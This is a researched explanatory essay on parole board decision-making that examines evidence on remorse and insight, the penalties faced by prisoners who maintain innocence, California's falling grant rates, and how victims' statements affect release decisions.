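Some research suggests that boards may be favoring the wrong explanations. In a 2001 study cited by Young and Chimowitz, Maruna compared how former prisoners explained their crimes. People who had stopped offending were more likely to blame temporary, outside causes, while persistent offenders tended to feel that they had little control over their lives. Giving up crime may have changed how people explained their past, rather than the explanations helping them stop. Even so, Maruna's findings are a reason not to treat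 every mention of circumstances as a warning sign.

Suppose remorse halves reoffending, which is a generous assumption. Of 1,000 prisoners, 500 are remorseful and 10% of them will reoffend, compared with 20% of the other 500. If members judge 60% of each group correctly, they will call 500 people remorseful, including 300 who are, and 70 of those 500 (14%) will reoffend. Of the 500 they call unremorseful, 80 (16%) will reoffend. So even if remorse has a strong effect, members misjudge it so often in this example that the reoffending rates of the people they call remorseful and unremorseful differ by only two percentage points.

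Jennifer Shaffer, who ran California's board until 2024, defends its process in CalMatters' *California's parole process is already arduous; be careful how you change it* (2026). She says that members follow a structured decision-making method and that few of the people they release commit new crimes. According to the California Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026), 2.7% of 6,220 released lifers were convicted of any new crime within three years, and 0.5% were convicted of a felony against a person.

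Those rates are very low, but they don't show that the insight test works, because nobody knows how many of the people the board refused would have done just as well. The board released 1,051 lifers in the year to June 2019, three times the 349 it released in the year to June 2012, and the reconviction rate fell from 3.2% to 2.2%. The two groups may not be comparable, because more people had become eligible in the meantime, but these figures give no sign that releasing more people meant releasing many dangerous ones.

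### Does remorse matter for its own sake?

A board might care about remorse even if it didn't predict reoffending. On one view, a person who condemns their own crime has joined the people who blame them for it, and so deserves less additional punishment than someone who still thinks the crime was acceptable. By expressing remorse, a person can also acknowledge the wrong to the victim in a way that serving time doesn't.

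The case of Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer, shows how remorse can matter to a board apart from the risk of reoffending. Latimer killed his severely disabled 12-year-old daughter, who was in constant pain, and received a life sentence for second-degree murder. In December 2007, after he had served seven years, the parole board refused him day parole, although psychological and prison reports confirmed that he was a low risk. Crowley, in *How claims of innocence affect parole*, writes that the board treated his lack of remorse as relevant, and that Latimer had thought he was doing the humane thing. It's hard to defend the refusal as a prediction that he would reoffend, because he was very unlikely to face the same situation again. It makes more sense as a moral judgment that he should regret taking a life, though someone who thinks he acted out of mercy could give him credit for not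 pretending to be sorry.

The moral argument has a legal basis in New York and Alaska, where boards may consider more than danger, but not in California.

*Parole and the Rule of Law*, an essay in Law & Liberty, argues that a board that demands remorse is often asking prisoners to lie, and that remorse is genuine only when it brings no reward. The second claim goes too far, since a prisoner can be truly sorry and also want to go home. But the prospect of release does make sincere and insincere prisoners sound alike, so a board that wants to be merciful to the remorseful may instead favor those who fake remorse well.

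Members could rely more on what prisoners have done than on what they say. California's commissioners already do this with restitution, the money that courts order offenders to pay. CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance* explains that the state takes half of a debtor's wages and half of any money sent from outside. To avoid this, some prisoners have their families send the money to someone who owes nothing, and that person usually keeps about 20%. Commissioners see this as a sign that the prisoner cares little about the victims. In the California Board of Parole Hearings' *December 2025 Minutes* (2026), Vanessa Nelson-Sloane of the advocacy group Life Support Alliance argues that avoiding restitution shouldn't be a reason to refuse parole.

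Paying restitution for years is harder to fake than a speech, so it's probably better evidence of remorse. But a prisoner's wish to keep more than $40 of the $80 he earns each month is weak evidence of whether he will be violent.

### Who does badly on a spoken test?

Shammas argues that preparing for a hearing takes a command of language and a kind of schooling that many prisoners lack. In one hearing he watched, a deputy commissioner praised a man's "prosocial attitude" and then asked whether he knew what that meant. Another California prisoner read from a sheet of paper, explaining that he didn't speak well, and the commissioner told him he was just giving her "the buzzwords". A third told his panel that a learning disability had kept him from learning to read. The deputy commissioner who described the case said, "I don't play by excuses."

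Some prisoners get help preparing. *The Truth Will Set You Free*, by a group that includes prisoners and teachers (Mo, Bower and colleagues), discusses how people write about insight, responsibility and remorse for California's board. But not everyone gets such help, and commissioners may hold it against those who do. One complained to Young and Chimowitz that prisoners were coming from reentry classes "preparing too much".

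The test may be hardest for people who can't control how they come across. An autistic prisoner may avoid eye contact or speak in a flat voice. Someone with trauma may go blank when a panel asks for the worst details, and a person speaking a second language may need memorized phrases to say anything complicated. A member could mistake any of this for coldness or rehearsal. Dementia is a particular problem because commissioners compare the prisoner's account with earlier ones, and a man who is losing his memory will contradict himself. (A prisoner who denies guilt faces a different difficulty, since he can't show remorse for something he says he didn't do.)

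These are reasons to expect unfair results, but it is unclear how often they change a decision. *Governing through Remorse*, a Canadian study of people whom courts label dangerous offenders, links expected displays of emotion to the high imprisonment rate of Indigenous people, but its cases involve sentencing rather than parole.

### Why did California's grant rate fall?

California's board granted parole in 39% of hearings in 2018, about 35% from 2019 to 2021, and 24% in 2025. Advocates think this is partly because more prisoners are old. Lilli Paratore of UnCommon Law, which represents prisoners at hearings, told CalMatters that people aged 60 or over accounted for 19% of hearings in 2013 and 32% now. Many of them began their sentences when almost nobody serving life got out, often in remote prisons with few programs, so they had little reason or opportunity to practice talking about their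 crimes. Their health may also decline between hearings.

The board's figures for recent years allow a rough check. Those for 2023 come from Drop LWOP's *Report of Significant events* (2025), which summarizes the board's previous report. The two groups below overlap, since someone who committed a crime when young may now be old.

| Year | All hearings | Eligible as youth offenders | Eligible as elderly |
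|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | 38% | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| 2025 | 24% | 28% | 23% |

The fall in the grant rate in 2024 was among youth offenders, and the rate for elderly prisoners didn't change. The elderly rate then dropped nine points in 2025. Based on the board's totals, prisoners not eligible as elderly had a grant rate of about 29% in 2024, slightly below the elderly rate. An increase in the number of older prisoners therefore can't explain the 2025 fall, because at 2024 rates it would have raised the overall grant rate a little. Prisoners also waived 12% more hearings in 2025, which should have raised the rate too if those who waived were mostly the ones who expected to lose.

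Older prisoners may well have difficulty with insight, but that difficulty is unlikely to have grown so much in a year. A change in what commissioners look at would fit the timing better. Paratore says they are paying more attention to medical records, confidential information, unemployment fraud and restitution. The tablets that California began giving prisoners in 2021 have also made calls and messages easier to search. The experts CalMatters interviewed didn't think any one cause explained the decline.

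## What happens to prisoners who say they are innocent?

A prisoner who didn't commit the crime can't honestly express remorse for it or explain why it happened. If he tells the parole board he is innocent, he sounds like a guilty man who hasn't changed, and his chance of parole falls. If he confesses to something he didn't do, his chance improves, but prosecutors may use the confession against him if he later tries to clear his name. Medwed (2008) named this choice the innocent prisoner's dilemma.

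A Utah judge convicted Bruce Goodman in 1986 of murdering a woman he had been seeing. He had always denied it, but in 2000 he told the parole board that he accepted responsibility, though he couldn't remember the killing. The board refused him parole anyway. By 2004, DNA tests had shown that the samples from the crime scene came from two other people. The state's lawyers still wouldn't declare him innocent and cited, among other reasons, what he had said at his parole hearing. They agreed to let a court throw out the conviction, so he went home without a finding of innocence.

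Robert Fennell never confessed to the 1984 New York murder for which he was serving 15 years to life, and his co-defendant testified after the trial to having acted alone. The board refused Fennell parole at his first hearing. Before his second, Medwed and a colleague at a law school clinic sent the board the evidence and argued that an innocent man couldn't honestly confess. The board released him. Medwed thinks Fennell would still have been in prison without the clinic's help, which most prisoners don't get.

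### How denial costs a prisoner parole

Some boards count denial directly against a prisoner. Utah's board used a printed form that listed complete acceptance of responsibility as a point in the prisoner's favor and denial as a point against. Other boards treat denial as a lack of remorse or insight, even when a court has accepted a plea without a confession. One New York man pleaded guilty to killing his wife under an Alford plea, which lets a defendant accept a conviction without admitting the act. Five years later the parole board refused him parole because he "accepted no responsibility". The state's highest court upheld the refusal in 2000, noting that nobody had promised him the board would treat him as innocent.

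Denial can also keep a prisoner out of the programs that boards want to see on his record. In Hawaii, Alvin Jardine III refused to enter a sex-abuse treatment program because he would have had to admit guilt. He had served almost 20 years when DNA evidence led a judge to throw out his convictions in 2011, according to The Tyee (2013), a Canadian news site. Most treatment programs for sex offenders would not accept people who denied their crimes, according to *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008), a research summary from Public Safety Canada.

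According to the same summary, evaluators often cite denial as a reason to rate someone as a higher risk. Medwed describes a Wisconsin man whom the state's parole commission called high-risk partly because he said he was innocent. Denial may even affect a statistical score. Colorado's scale adds points for minimizing the crime, so an assessor could easily add them for a prisoner who denies it. A board member who follows that score exactly would still penalize the denial.

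These effects add up. A board member may refuse parole to a prisoner because he shows no remorse, hasn't finished treatment and has a high clinical risk rating. All three may result from his saying he is innocent, even though they look like separate reasons.

### How large is the penalty?

Nobody knows how prisoners who say they are innocent fare before parole boards. The only comparison of grant rates that Medwed gives is British and dates from 2003, when the Parole Board granted parole in 24% of cases where the prisoner maintained innocence and 51% of all cases. The 51% includes the prisoners who maintained innocence, so the gap between them and those who admitted guilt was a little wider. For example, if one applicant in ten denied guilt, the grant rate for the rest was 54%.

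Some of that gap may reflect the crimes deniers were convicted of rather than a penalty for denial. Suppose a board releases 20% of people convicted of sex offenses and 50% of everyone else, whether or not they admit guilt. If 80 of every 100 deniers were convicted of sex offenses, the deniers' grant rate will be 26%. If only 20 of every 100 other applicants were convicted of sex offenses, the other applicants' grant rate will be 44%. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare people with similar crimes, records and scores, and the 2003 figures don't allow that.

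Medwed's evidence on the United States comes from individual cases and what board members say. According to *Confessions are not reliable when it comes to parole* (The New York Times, 2014), admitting guilt is "essentially a prerequisite" for parole in many jurisdictions. That may be true of some boards, but the British board released about a quarter of people who denied guilt.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people whom boards refused parole and courts later cleared. Thomas Doswell spent 19 years in Pennsylvania prisons for a rape he didn't commit, and the board refused him four times because he wouldn't accept responsibility. In New York, the board refused parole to all five teenagers convicted in the Central Park jogger case, partly because they lacked remorse, before another man confessed and his DNA matched.

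Such cases prove that boards have kept innocent people in prison for telling the truth, but not how often. Courts clear only the people who can find new evidence, and Medwed cites an estimate that 80% to 90% of criminal cases have no biological evidence to test. The known cases also leave out most innocent prisoners who confessed to the board and were released. They had less reason to keep fighting their convictions, and those who did had a confession on record.

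Some prisoners who keep saying they are innocent are guilty. Benjamin LaGuer maintained his innocence for years in Massachusetts, and the board refused him parole partly because he wouldn't admit the crime. DNA tests later linked him to it.

### How many deniers are innocent?

In 2014 Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, said that only a "tiny" percentage of prisoners refuse to admit guilt because they are innocent. *The Idiots Guide to Fixing Parole* (2014), a post on the criminal law blog Simple Justice, demanded his evidence. Even if Cassell is right that they are a tiny share of all prisoners, they could be a substantial share of those who deny guilt.

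If 3% of 1,000 prisoners are innocent, and all 30 of them deny the crime along with a fifth of the guilty, then 224 people deny it and about 13% of them are telling the truth. Medwed cites an estimate by the legal scholar Michael Risinger that at least 3.3% of people sentenced to death for rape-murders in the 1980s were innocent. He also cites Justice Antonin Scalia's figure of 0.027% for all felony convictions, which would make only about one denier in 700 innocent. Samuel Gross, who studies exonerations, called Scalia's figure flatly wrong and the true rate unknowable. A board therefore can't tell how likely a particular prisoner is to be innocent, and the rate probably differs a lot between crimes.

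Medwed argues that boards should take claims of innocence seriously because denial hurts a prisoner's chances of parole so much. This has some force, since a guilty person who only wants to get out would do better to apologize. But guilty people also have reasons to keep denying the crime. Takahashi's *Examination of the Relationship Between Denial/Minimization and Recidivism Among Sexual Offenders* cites interviews with men who had first denied sex crimes and later admitted them. About 70% said they had kept denying because they were afraid of losing the support of family and friends.

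### Does denial predict reoffending?

The usual justification for penalizing prisoners who deny guilt is that people have to admit a problem before they can change. Researchers have tested this mostly on people convicted of sex offenses, and on average those who deny their crimes don't seem to reoffend more. Public Safety Canada's summary gives the same rate of new sex crimes for those who admit and those who deny, about 10% to 15% after five years. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon pooled many studies in 2005 and also found that denial did not predict new sex crimes.

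Pooling weak studies can't fully correct their flaws, though. Lund (2000), in *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*, examined the seven studies of denial in an earlier pooled analysis. The studies defined denial in different ways, their samples were small, few of the men reoffended, and deniers had not always had the same access to treatment. Suppose denial doubles the risk of a new sex crime, from 10% to 20%, and a researcher follows 50 men who deny their crimes and 50 who admit them. On average, ten deniers and five admitters would reoffend, a gap that chance could easily produce. Several studies of this size could fail to find an effect that would matter a great deal to a parole board.

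Larger studies since then haven't supported the assumption that denial predicts reoffending. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2008), in *Denial and Minimization Among Sexual Offenders*, followed 436 Canadian men for more than five years on average. Denying or minimizing the crime after treatment did not predict a new sex crime. In a subset of 102 men who had no further treatment, the degree of minimization did help predict one, but only in combination with the man's statistical risk.

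Takahashi studied 1,484 men in Japan whose convictions for sex offenses became final in the year to June 2009. Within five years of conviction, 5.0% of those who had denied or minimized the crime had committed another sex crime, compared with 15.7% of the rest. The gap partly reflects small numbers and differences between the groups. Takahashi tested the difference among the 753 men on probation, all of whom he could follow for the full five years. Only 80 of them had denied or minimized the crime, and one of those committed another sex crime. After he controlled for known risk factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant. One reoffender is far too few to show that denial makes a man safer, but nothing in the results suggests that it makes him more dangerous.

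The Japanese study also applies only loosely to parole hearings. Takahashi used court records from the end of the trial, when a man may be denying the crime to avoid prison. Someone who still denies everything after 15 years in prison may be a different kind of person. Only 27 of the 1,484 men in the study denied the crime completely.

Nunes and colleagues (2007) found an important exception to the overall finding in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*. Denial was linked to more new sex crimes among low-risk men and men who had abused relatives, but not among men whose victims were unrelated to them. Takahashi notes one possible reason: some men may deny the abuse in order to get back to the victim. So a board member might have a sound reason to depart from a low score when a man convicted of abusing his daughter insists that nothing happened and plans to live with her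 again. That reason wouldn't apply to a burglar or to a man convicted of attacking a stranger.

There is hardly any evidence on whether denial predicts reoffending among people convicted of murder or robbery. England's Parole Board tells its members that there isn't enough research on offenses other than sex crimes. Boards that treat denial as a sign of danger in murder cases are therefore relying on a theory that researchers have barely tested for murder, and that did badly in studies of sex crimes, where they have tested it most.

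### Can a board judge someone who admits nothing?

Boards reply that they can't retry the case. They have no staff to reinvestigate an old crime, and a jury or judge has already decided it. A chairman of the Texas board told a newspaper in 2001 that arguments about guilt "should rest with the courts". Courts in Massachusetts, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington have allowed boards to refuse parole because a prisoner denies guilt. Medwed said in a radio interview, This Is Hell!'s *Guilty Until Further Notice* (2022), that the courts may want new evidence an innocent prisoner doesn't have, while the board sends him back to the courts.

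Parole boards are right that they shouldn't retry the case, but a member can assume the prisoner is guilty and still ask whether his denial makes him more likely to reoffend.

The boards' better argument is that they need some account of the crime to judge whether a prisoner has changed. A panel can ask a man who says he killed someone in a drunken rage about his drinking and his temper, but it doesn't know what should have changed in a man who says he wasn't there.

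In England and Wales, the courts settled the main rule in *Regina v Parole Board and others ex parte Oyston* (2000). Lord Bingham held that a board would almost always be wrong to treat a prisoner's denial of guilt as irrelevant or as necessarily conclusive. The Parole Board's *Guidance on prisoners who maintain their innocence* (2024) says that members must take the conviction as correct and give "no credence" to the denial. But members cannot lawfully refuse release solely because of the denial, without considering how it affects risk. The board also calls denial "not a valid measure of risk" and says that it can help someone stay out of trouble by preserving family ties or reducing shame.

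Members are supposed to start from the known facts of the crime and ask what risk factors a person who did it would probably have. Then they look for those factors in the rest of the prisoner's life. If a man convicted of a stabbing outside a bar says someone else did it, the panel can still ask whether he used to carry a knife, how much he drank and who his friends were, and then look at what he has done about these things since. The board adds that newer treatment programs no longer require prisoners to admit their offending, so people who deny guilt should have more to show at a hearing.

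This method works worst when the crime itself is the only sign of the problem. The board acknowledges that a panel can't discuss or assess a man's sexual deviance if he denies a sex offense. If he has no other convictions, the panel may have little evidence except his age, his conduct in prison and his risk score.

The rule also leaves the board wide discretion to refuse release. English courts accept that denial can sometimes be "determinative", and the board can lawfully refuse a prisoner for not taking a program, even if he avoided it because he denies the crime. *Challenge to Parole Board's Refusal to Grant Release Dismissed*, a case note from Francis Taylor Building, a London barristers' chambers, describes a man serving life for murdering a baby boy. He argued that the board had put him in a catch-22 when it refused him in 2020, mainly because he still denied the murder. The judge applied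 the *Oyston* rule and dismissed his claim.

The board also advises members to write that they know denial isn't necessarily a barrier to release, and warns that a refusal can be challenged if it appears to be based mainly on denial. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes written decisions poor evidence of how much denial counted, because a careful panel will include the sentence whatever weight it gave denial.

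Prisoners' accounts suggest that the pressure to confess goes well beyond the hearing. In *Progression and parole*, Burtt (2022) interviewed by letter 64 prisoners in England and Wales who maintained their innocence. They said doing so affected their privileges, their relations with senior staff, their progress through the system and their chances of parole. These are the perceptions of people with a strong grievance, and Burtt collected them before the 2024 guidance, so they can't show whether it has helped.

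In California, too, state law forbids the board to require an admission of guilt when it sets parole dates, but Medwed cites a former prisoner who said a commissioner had told him, "If you don't admit that you did this crime, you'll never get out."

### Sending the question to someone else

Medwed suggests that boards refer plausible claims to innocence projects or official commissions, and that states limit how prosecutors can use what prisoners say at parole hearings. The second change would have helped Goodman. Cassell proposed more narrowly that refusing to admit guilt should no longer be an absolute bar to parole, though he wanted a further requirement for prisoners who refuse.

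A Minnesota case shows how a referral could work. In 2024, the attorney general's Conviction Review Unit concluded that Brian Pippitt, who was serving life for a 1998 murder, had not committed it. The state's Board of Pardons then commuted his sentence, which made him eligible for parole but left his conviction in place, according to The Independent's *Man convicted of murder released from prison after 26 years*. The unit had reviewed 1,151 applications since 2021 and recommended exoneration in three, so few prisoners can expect this kind of help.

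Some boards can already hear evidence of innocence where the law provides for it. In 2026 Ohio's parole board held a hearing on a pardon for Tyrone Noling, who has spent three decades on death row for a double murder he denies. His evidence included witnesses' retractions, and a former sheriff was due to testify on his behalf, according to CBS News' *Ohio death row inmate, backed by ex-sheriff and celebrities, asks parole board*. The board only advises the governor in such cases, and Noling's hearing was the first for anyone on Ohio's death row since 2020.

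## How much difference do victims make?

Nearly every US jurisdiction gives crime victims a legal right to address the parole board before it decides, according to the National Crime Victim Law Institute's *Overview of Victims' Right to Be Heard in Connection with Parole* (2018). Researchers disagree about whether this changes many decisions. In Pennsylvania and Alabama in the early 1990s, victims' input predicted refusals better than the prisoner's conduct in prison. Later studies in New Jersey and California found no clear effect once they controlled for other factors.

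### How victims take part

Most states accept written statements from victims, and many let them speak in person. Some also take input by phone, video link or recording. Missouri gives victims an unusually wide choice. They can testify with or without the prisoner in the room, call or write to the board, or meet a member privately at its central office. The New Jersey State Parole Board treats victims' testimony as confidential. In some states, a victim's statement from the sentencing hearing stays in the file, so board members may read it even if the victim has since changed their mind.

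Prosecutors can also speak for victims. In California, a prosecutor from the office that won the conviction may comment on the crime, recommend a decision and read victims' statements. The prosecutor also has the right to speak last. *Prosecutors, Parole, and Evidence* (Murcia, 2022) cites insiders' estimates that Los Angeles prosecutors opposed parole in about 80% of cases under Jackie Lacey, the district attorney until 2020. It also quotes a California prosecutor who opposed a man's release but said the man had made as much progress as any prisoner the prosecutor had seen at these hearings. Lacey's successor, George Gascón, ordered his staff to stop attending hearings for people serving life. The county sheriff then offered to send deputies instead.

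Victims' statements became a regular part of sentencing in the 1980s and spread to parole. *Victims' Rights and the Parole Hearing* (May, 1989) describes one result of a national victims' rights movement, a 1988 Utah law that let victims and their families testify before the parole board.

California voters went further in November 2008 by passing Marsy's Law. Weisberg, Mukamal and Segall (2011) explain in *Life in Limbo* that the law lets the victim, family members and two representatives speak at the parole hearings of people serving life. The board must hear them without interruption and consider everything they say, and neither the prisoner nor his lawyer may question them.

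Marsy's Law also changed how long a prisoner waits after a refusal. Panels used to start from one year and could go up to five. They now start from 15 years, and can reduce the wait to ten, seven, five or three only if there is clear and convincing evidence that public safety doesn't require a longer one. Richardson (2011), in *Impact of Marsy's Law on Parole in California*, writes that the law's supporters wanted both longer waits and more victims at hearings.

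*Justice for None*, from the defense lawyers' association NACDL, cites research finding that the wait doubled from 2.5 to 5 years, and attributes this to victims' right to be heard. But the new starting point would have lengthened waits even if no victim had attended a hearing.

### What must boards do with a victim's statement?

Parole board members usually only have to consider a victim's statement. The Code of Alabama's *Submission of victim's statement into prisoner's records* (2013) provides that a victim's written statement "shall be considered" before release, but doesn't specify how much weight it should get. A member probably complies whether they read the statement and ignore it or refuse parole because of it.

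In *In re Vicks*, which the state prison department (CDCR) quotes in *Parole Grant Trends for Long-Term Offenders*, California's Supreme Court held that a victim's participation need not be relevant to the parole decision, and that what matters is "that the victim be acknowledged and respected". It added that the law doesn't authorize the board to base decisions on victims' opinions or public outcry. California victims still have a right to tell the board whether they think the prisoner is suitable for parole, but members must decide that question on other grounds.

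### The studies that found a large effect

Caplan's review also describes an early Pennsylvania pilot study, in which Parsonage, Bernat and Helfgott randomly sampled 100 cases where victims had given input and 100 where they had not. Victims' input had the greatest effect of the four factors that best explained parole refusals. The others were poor conduct in prison, an injury to the victim and the number of prior convictions. Input still mattered after the researchers allowed for the board's own guideline scores.

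Smith, Watkins and Morgan studied 316 people in Alabama whose violent crimes had injured someone and whose cases came up between June 1993 and May 1994. The board refused release more often when it received more letters opposing it, and a victim's attendance at the hearing had a greater effect than a letter-writing campaign. In 2005, Morgan and Smith examined the state's files on 762 people convicted of Class A felonies, the most serious class. They found that victims' participation predicted decisions better than conduct in prison or rehabilitation programs.

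In Nebraska, Proctor sampled 361 prisoners from reviews in 1993–94 and found them "four times less likely" to get parole if someone opposed it at the hearing. Proctor counted opposition from the general public as well as from victims. The figure could mean a quarter of the chance or a quarter of the odds, which regressions like this often estimate. If 80% of unopposed prisoners get parole, a quarter of that chance is 20%, but a quarter of the odds (4 to 1 becoming 1 to 1) is a 50% chance. Either drop would be large, at 60 or 30 percentage points.

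### The studies that didn't

Caplan thought these samples were too narrow because they left out most nonviolent prisoners and gave researchers little information about input in favor of release. In *Parole Release Decisions* (2010), he used a representative sample of 820 prisoners eligible for parole in New Jersey and recorded positive and negative input, spoken and written. Victims' input did not significantly predict release, but conduct in prison, the severity of the crime and the criminal record did. Spoken input had more effect than written, as in Alabama, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

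Weisberg and colleagues analyzed nearly 450 California parole hearing transcripts from 2007 to 2010 and found that the board granted parole less than half as often when victims attended. They warned that this was only a correlation. *Predicting Parole Grants* (Young, Mukamal and Favre-Bulle, 2016) analyzed the full sample of 754 hearings from which those transcripts came and, after controlling for more than 20 factors, found that victims' attendance had no significant effect.

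They think this is partly because victims are more likely to attend a prisoner's first hearing, and California's board rarely grants parole at first hearings, whoever is there. Prosecutors' opposition did reduce a prisoner's chances significantly, but their support made no significant difference compared with their absence.

The California result is weaker evidence against victims' influence than it seems. Victims attend only about 10% of the state's hearings, which would be about 75 of the 754. The board granted parole in about 8% of hearings in 2008, so at that rate about six of the 75 prisoners would have got parole. If victims' attendance had halved the prisoners' chances, only about three would have got it. A regression with 20 other factors is unlikely to detect a difference of three people.

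The regression may also have attributed some of the victims' influence to prosecutors. A prosecutor can read out a victim's statement or oppose release at the victim's request. If the researcher holds the prosecutor's position constant, the estimate of the victim's influence leaves out that part.

### What could reconcile them?

The findings probably differ partly because the researchers studied different prisoners. The Alabama samples were made up of people convicted of grave crimes. Many of New Jersey's 820 prisoners had presumably committed lesser ones, about which victims may have had less to say. If victims' opposition matters a lot in a few violent cases and hardly at all in the rest, a study of violent cases will find a strong effect and a study of all prisoners may find none, and both could be correct. Caplan concluded that findings about victims' input may not carry over from one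 type of prisoner, or one board, to another.

If victims are most likely to attend hearings for the worst crimes, the severity of the crime may explain some of the gap in California's raw grant rates. It explains less of the Alabama results, because everyone in that sample had committed a serious crime.

Researchers can also miss an effect by counting all victim input together. Suppose a board releases 40% of prisoners when it hears from no victim, 30% when a victim objects and 70% when a victim supports release. If 75 of 100 victims object and 25 support release, the board will release 40 prisoners, the same rate as when it hears from no victim. A researcher who recorded only whether a victim had taken part would find no effect, even though victims had changed many of the decisions. This can't explain the New Jersey result, because Caplan recorded objections and support separately. Objections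 there seemed to lower the odds of release more than support raised them, and support had no measurable effect.

The boards' rules may matter as well. New Jersey's presumption in favor of release gives members little legal room to refuse parole because a victim is still angry. Alabama's board has much more freedom, and since prisoners there can't attend their hearings, a member may see a crying victim but never the prisoner. Nobody seems to have tested whether these differences explain the results, and a test would be difficult with so few states to compare.

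The National Crime Victim Law Institute thinks current research largely fails to support critics' fears about victims' influence, citing the New Jersey study and the middling rank that board chairs gave victims' input in the Robina survey. The ranking does little to allay those fears, though, because the institute also notes that victims often have information about the nature and severity of the crime, which the chairs ranked highest. A statement that makes the crime seem worse could change a decision without any member thinking that victims' input was the reason.

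Victims' opposition probably reduces the chance of release in serious cases before boards with wide discretion. The size of the effect today is unclear, because the large estimates come from cases about 30 years old.

### When the victim wants the prisoner home

Victims who ask for release seem to have less influence than those who oppose it. In Smith, Watkins and Morgan's study, letters in favor of release had little effect, and the New Jersey results were similar. Supportive victims may often be relatives, and board members might expect relatives to ask for release however dangerous the prisoner is.

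At a hearing in Louisiana in August 2025, Jessie Soileau asked a five-member panel to free her son Ray. He was nearing the last years of a 14-year sentence for punching her in the eye, fighting the police who came to arrest him, and earlier crimes. According to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years*, she told the panel that she had only one leg and several health problems, and needed his help. Ray said he had been off his medication on the day of the attack. The assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him had known him for 24 years and also supported his release.

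Four members voted to release him. The fifth, Carolyn Stapleton, had worked in victims' services in law enforcement for 20 years and considered him a danger to his family. "I know she needs you," she told him, "but she doesn't need that kind of help." Parole required a unanimous vote, so her vote blocked it. Under a 2024 state law, he must wait five years to apply again instead of two.

Stapleton's reason had some merit. A person who depends on a relative for care may accept a danger that the board shouldn't, and some victims of family violence ask for release because they are afraid. But the mother and the police knew the prisoner well, and their evidence was more recent than the crime. The refusal could also only delay his return, because his sentence will end. Parole would have let the state supervise him and perhaps require him to take his medication.

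The voting rule makes it easier for a victim to block release than to secure it. If each of five members is 80% likely to accept a victim's plea for release, and they decide independently, all five will accept it only about a third of the time. A victim who opposes release needs to convince only one member. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, has said that members should prioritize the recommendations of victims and law enforcement. In this case the injured mother and the police agreed, but the board did not follow their recommendation.

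### Which reasons for listening justify a different decision?

Victims may know something about how dangerous the prisoner is, they may deserve a say in the punishment, and they deserve respect and protection whatever the board decides. These are separate reasons to listen to victims, and not all of them justify changing the decision.

Information about danger can justify changing the board's decision in any state. If a prisoner has been threatening his former wife in phone calls, she may be the only person who can tell the board. Members should treat this like any other evidence, by asking whether it is new and true. A victim's account of the crime is rarely new, because the board already has the record. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *How crime victims keep their offenders behind bars* (2021) reports the Prison Policy Initiative's objection that survivors can't say much about whether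 a prisoner has changed, because they haven't seen him for years. That is a good objection when the victim was a stranger, but not when she is a mother or former partner who is still in touch with the prisoner.

The rules that protect victims make their information harder to check. A California prisoner can't question the person accusing him of threats, and a New Jersey prisoner may not know what the victim told the board. There are good reasons for both rules, since few people would report a threat if the man who made it could cross-examine them. But a board that relies on such a statement should look for confirmation, such as in recorded calls or letters. A victim's fear can also be real without being evidence that the prisoner is dangerous, since someone can be terrified of a man who is now 70 and harmless.

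**Giving victims a say in punishment** could justify changing the decision only where the board is allowed to decide on punishment, as in New York and Alaska. Some people think a crime wrongs the victim above all, so the victim should help decide when the punishment is enough. Victims can also describe harm the judge couldn't have known about. If doctors expected a man to recover from a shooting and he is still in a wheelchair 15 years later, the crime did more damage than it seemed to at sentencing.

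This supports giving weight to the harm, but not necessarily to what the victim wants. Suppose two men commit the same robbery and do the same harm, but only one of the victims forgives. If the board follows the victims' wishes, the other man may serve five years longer because his victim is less forgiving. Morgan and Smith, quoted in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, ask whether it is fair to punish a low-risk prisoner further because victims come to the hearing to protest.

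A prisoner quoted in San Quentin News' *Experts question role of victims, survivors in parole hearings* complained that victims who haven't healed shouldn't be able to "judge" him, and suggested they first go through self-healing groups. Requiring that would ask too much of people who did nothing wrong. His complaint makes more sense as an objection to boards that let victims act as judges.

Respect and safety are reasons for boards to hear every victim who wants to speak, but they usually justify changing only the conditions of release. A board can forbid the prisoner to contact the victim, keep him out of her town, or give her time to move before he gets out. In Pennsylvania, a state victim advocate can petition the board on a victim's behalf to refuse parole or impose special conditions. Colorado lets victims comment on both release and its conditions. If no condition would keep a particular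 victim safe, the board has a reason to refuse parole, but that reason is the danger the prisoner poses.

Respect for victims requires the board to be honest about what a statement can achieve, but not to do what the victim asks. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Victim submissions to parole boards* notes that victims' satisfaction often depends on how the purpose of their submissions is defined. It cites a review of victims' statements in South Australia's sentencing courts that called them a case of "expectations dashed", because victims had expected to influence the sentence. A California victim who speaks at a murderer's parole hearing may believe that her opinion will decide the case. CDCR's *A Guide for Writing Victim Impact Statements* describes the purpose more modestly, as helping the panel understand how the crime has affected her and her family.

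### The luck of having a victim who speaks

If victims influence decisions, a prisoner's release depends partly on whether the victim survived, can be found and wants to take part. Suppose two men commit similar murders. One victim had three sisters who attend every hearing, and the other was a runaway whose family nobody traced. The second man did nothing to deserve an easier hearing, but no one opposes his release except perhaps a prosecutor.

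Who speaks at a hearing depends partly on practical matters. Some states notify victims automatically, and others only if they have asked. According to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Victim Services*, the state notifies victims of violent crimes and the families of abused children. New Jersey's board says it can't identify and contact all the victims in cases sentenced before July 11, 1984, so the people who have been in prison longest may be the least likely to face a victim at a hearing. Money also affects who attends. Crime Victims United's *Parole Hearings*, a guide by a victims' group, urges victims to attend in person and describes state travel grants of up to $100 for a limited number of people. A victim who lives far from the prison and can't take a day off work may be just as opposed to release as one who lives nearby.

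These differences could also affect racial groups unequally. Karteron (2022), in *Parole, Victim Impact Evidence, and Race*, cites research showing that killing a white victim makes a death sentence more likely, and suspects that parole boards may respond to victims in a similar way. She calls for data, because researchers have hardly studied this in parole. In the Pennsylvania study, the prisoner was white in 70% of the cases with victims' input, while Black prisoners were the largest group (47%) in the cases without it. The study recorded the prisoners' race but not the victims', so it doesn't show whether board members gave more weight to white victims.

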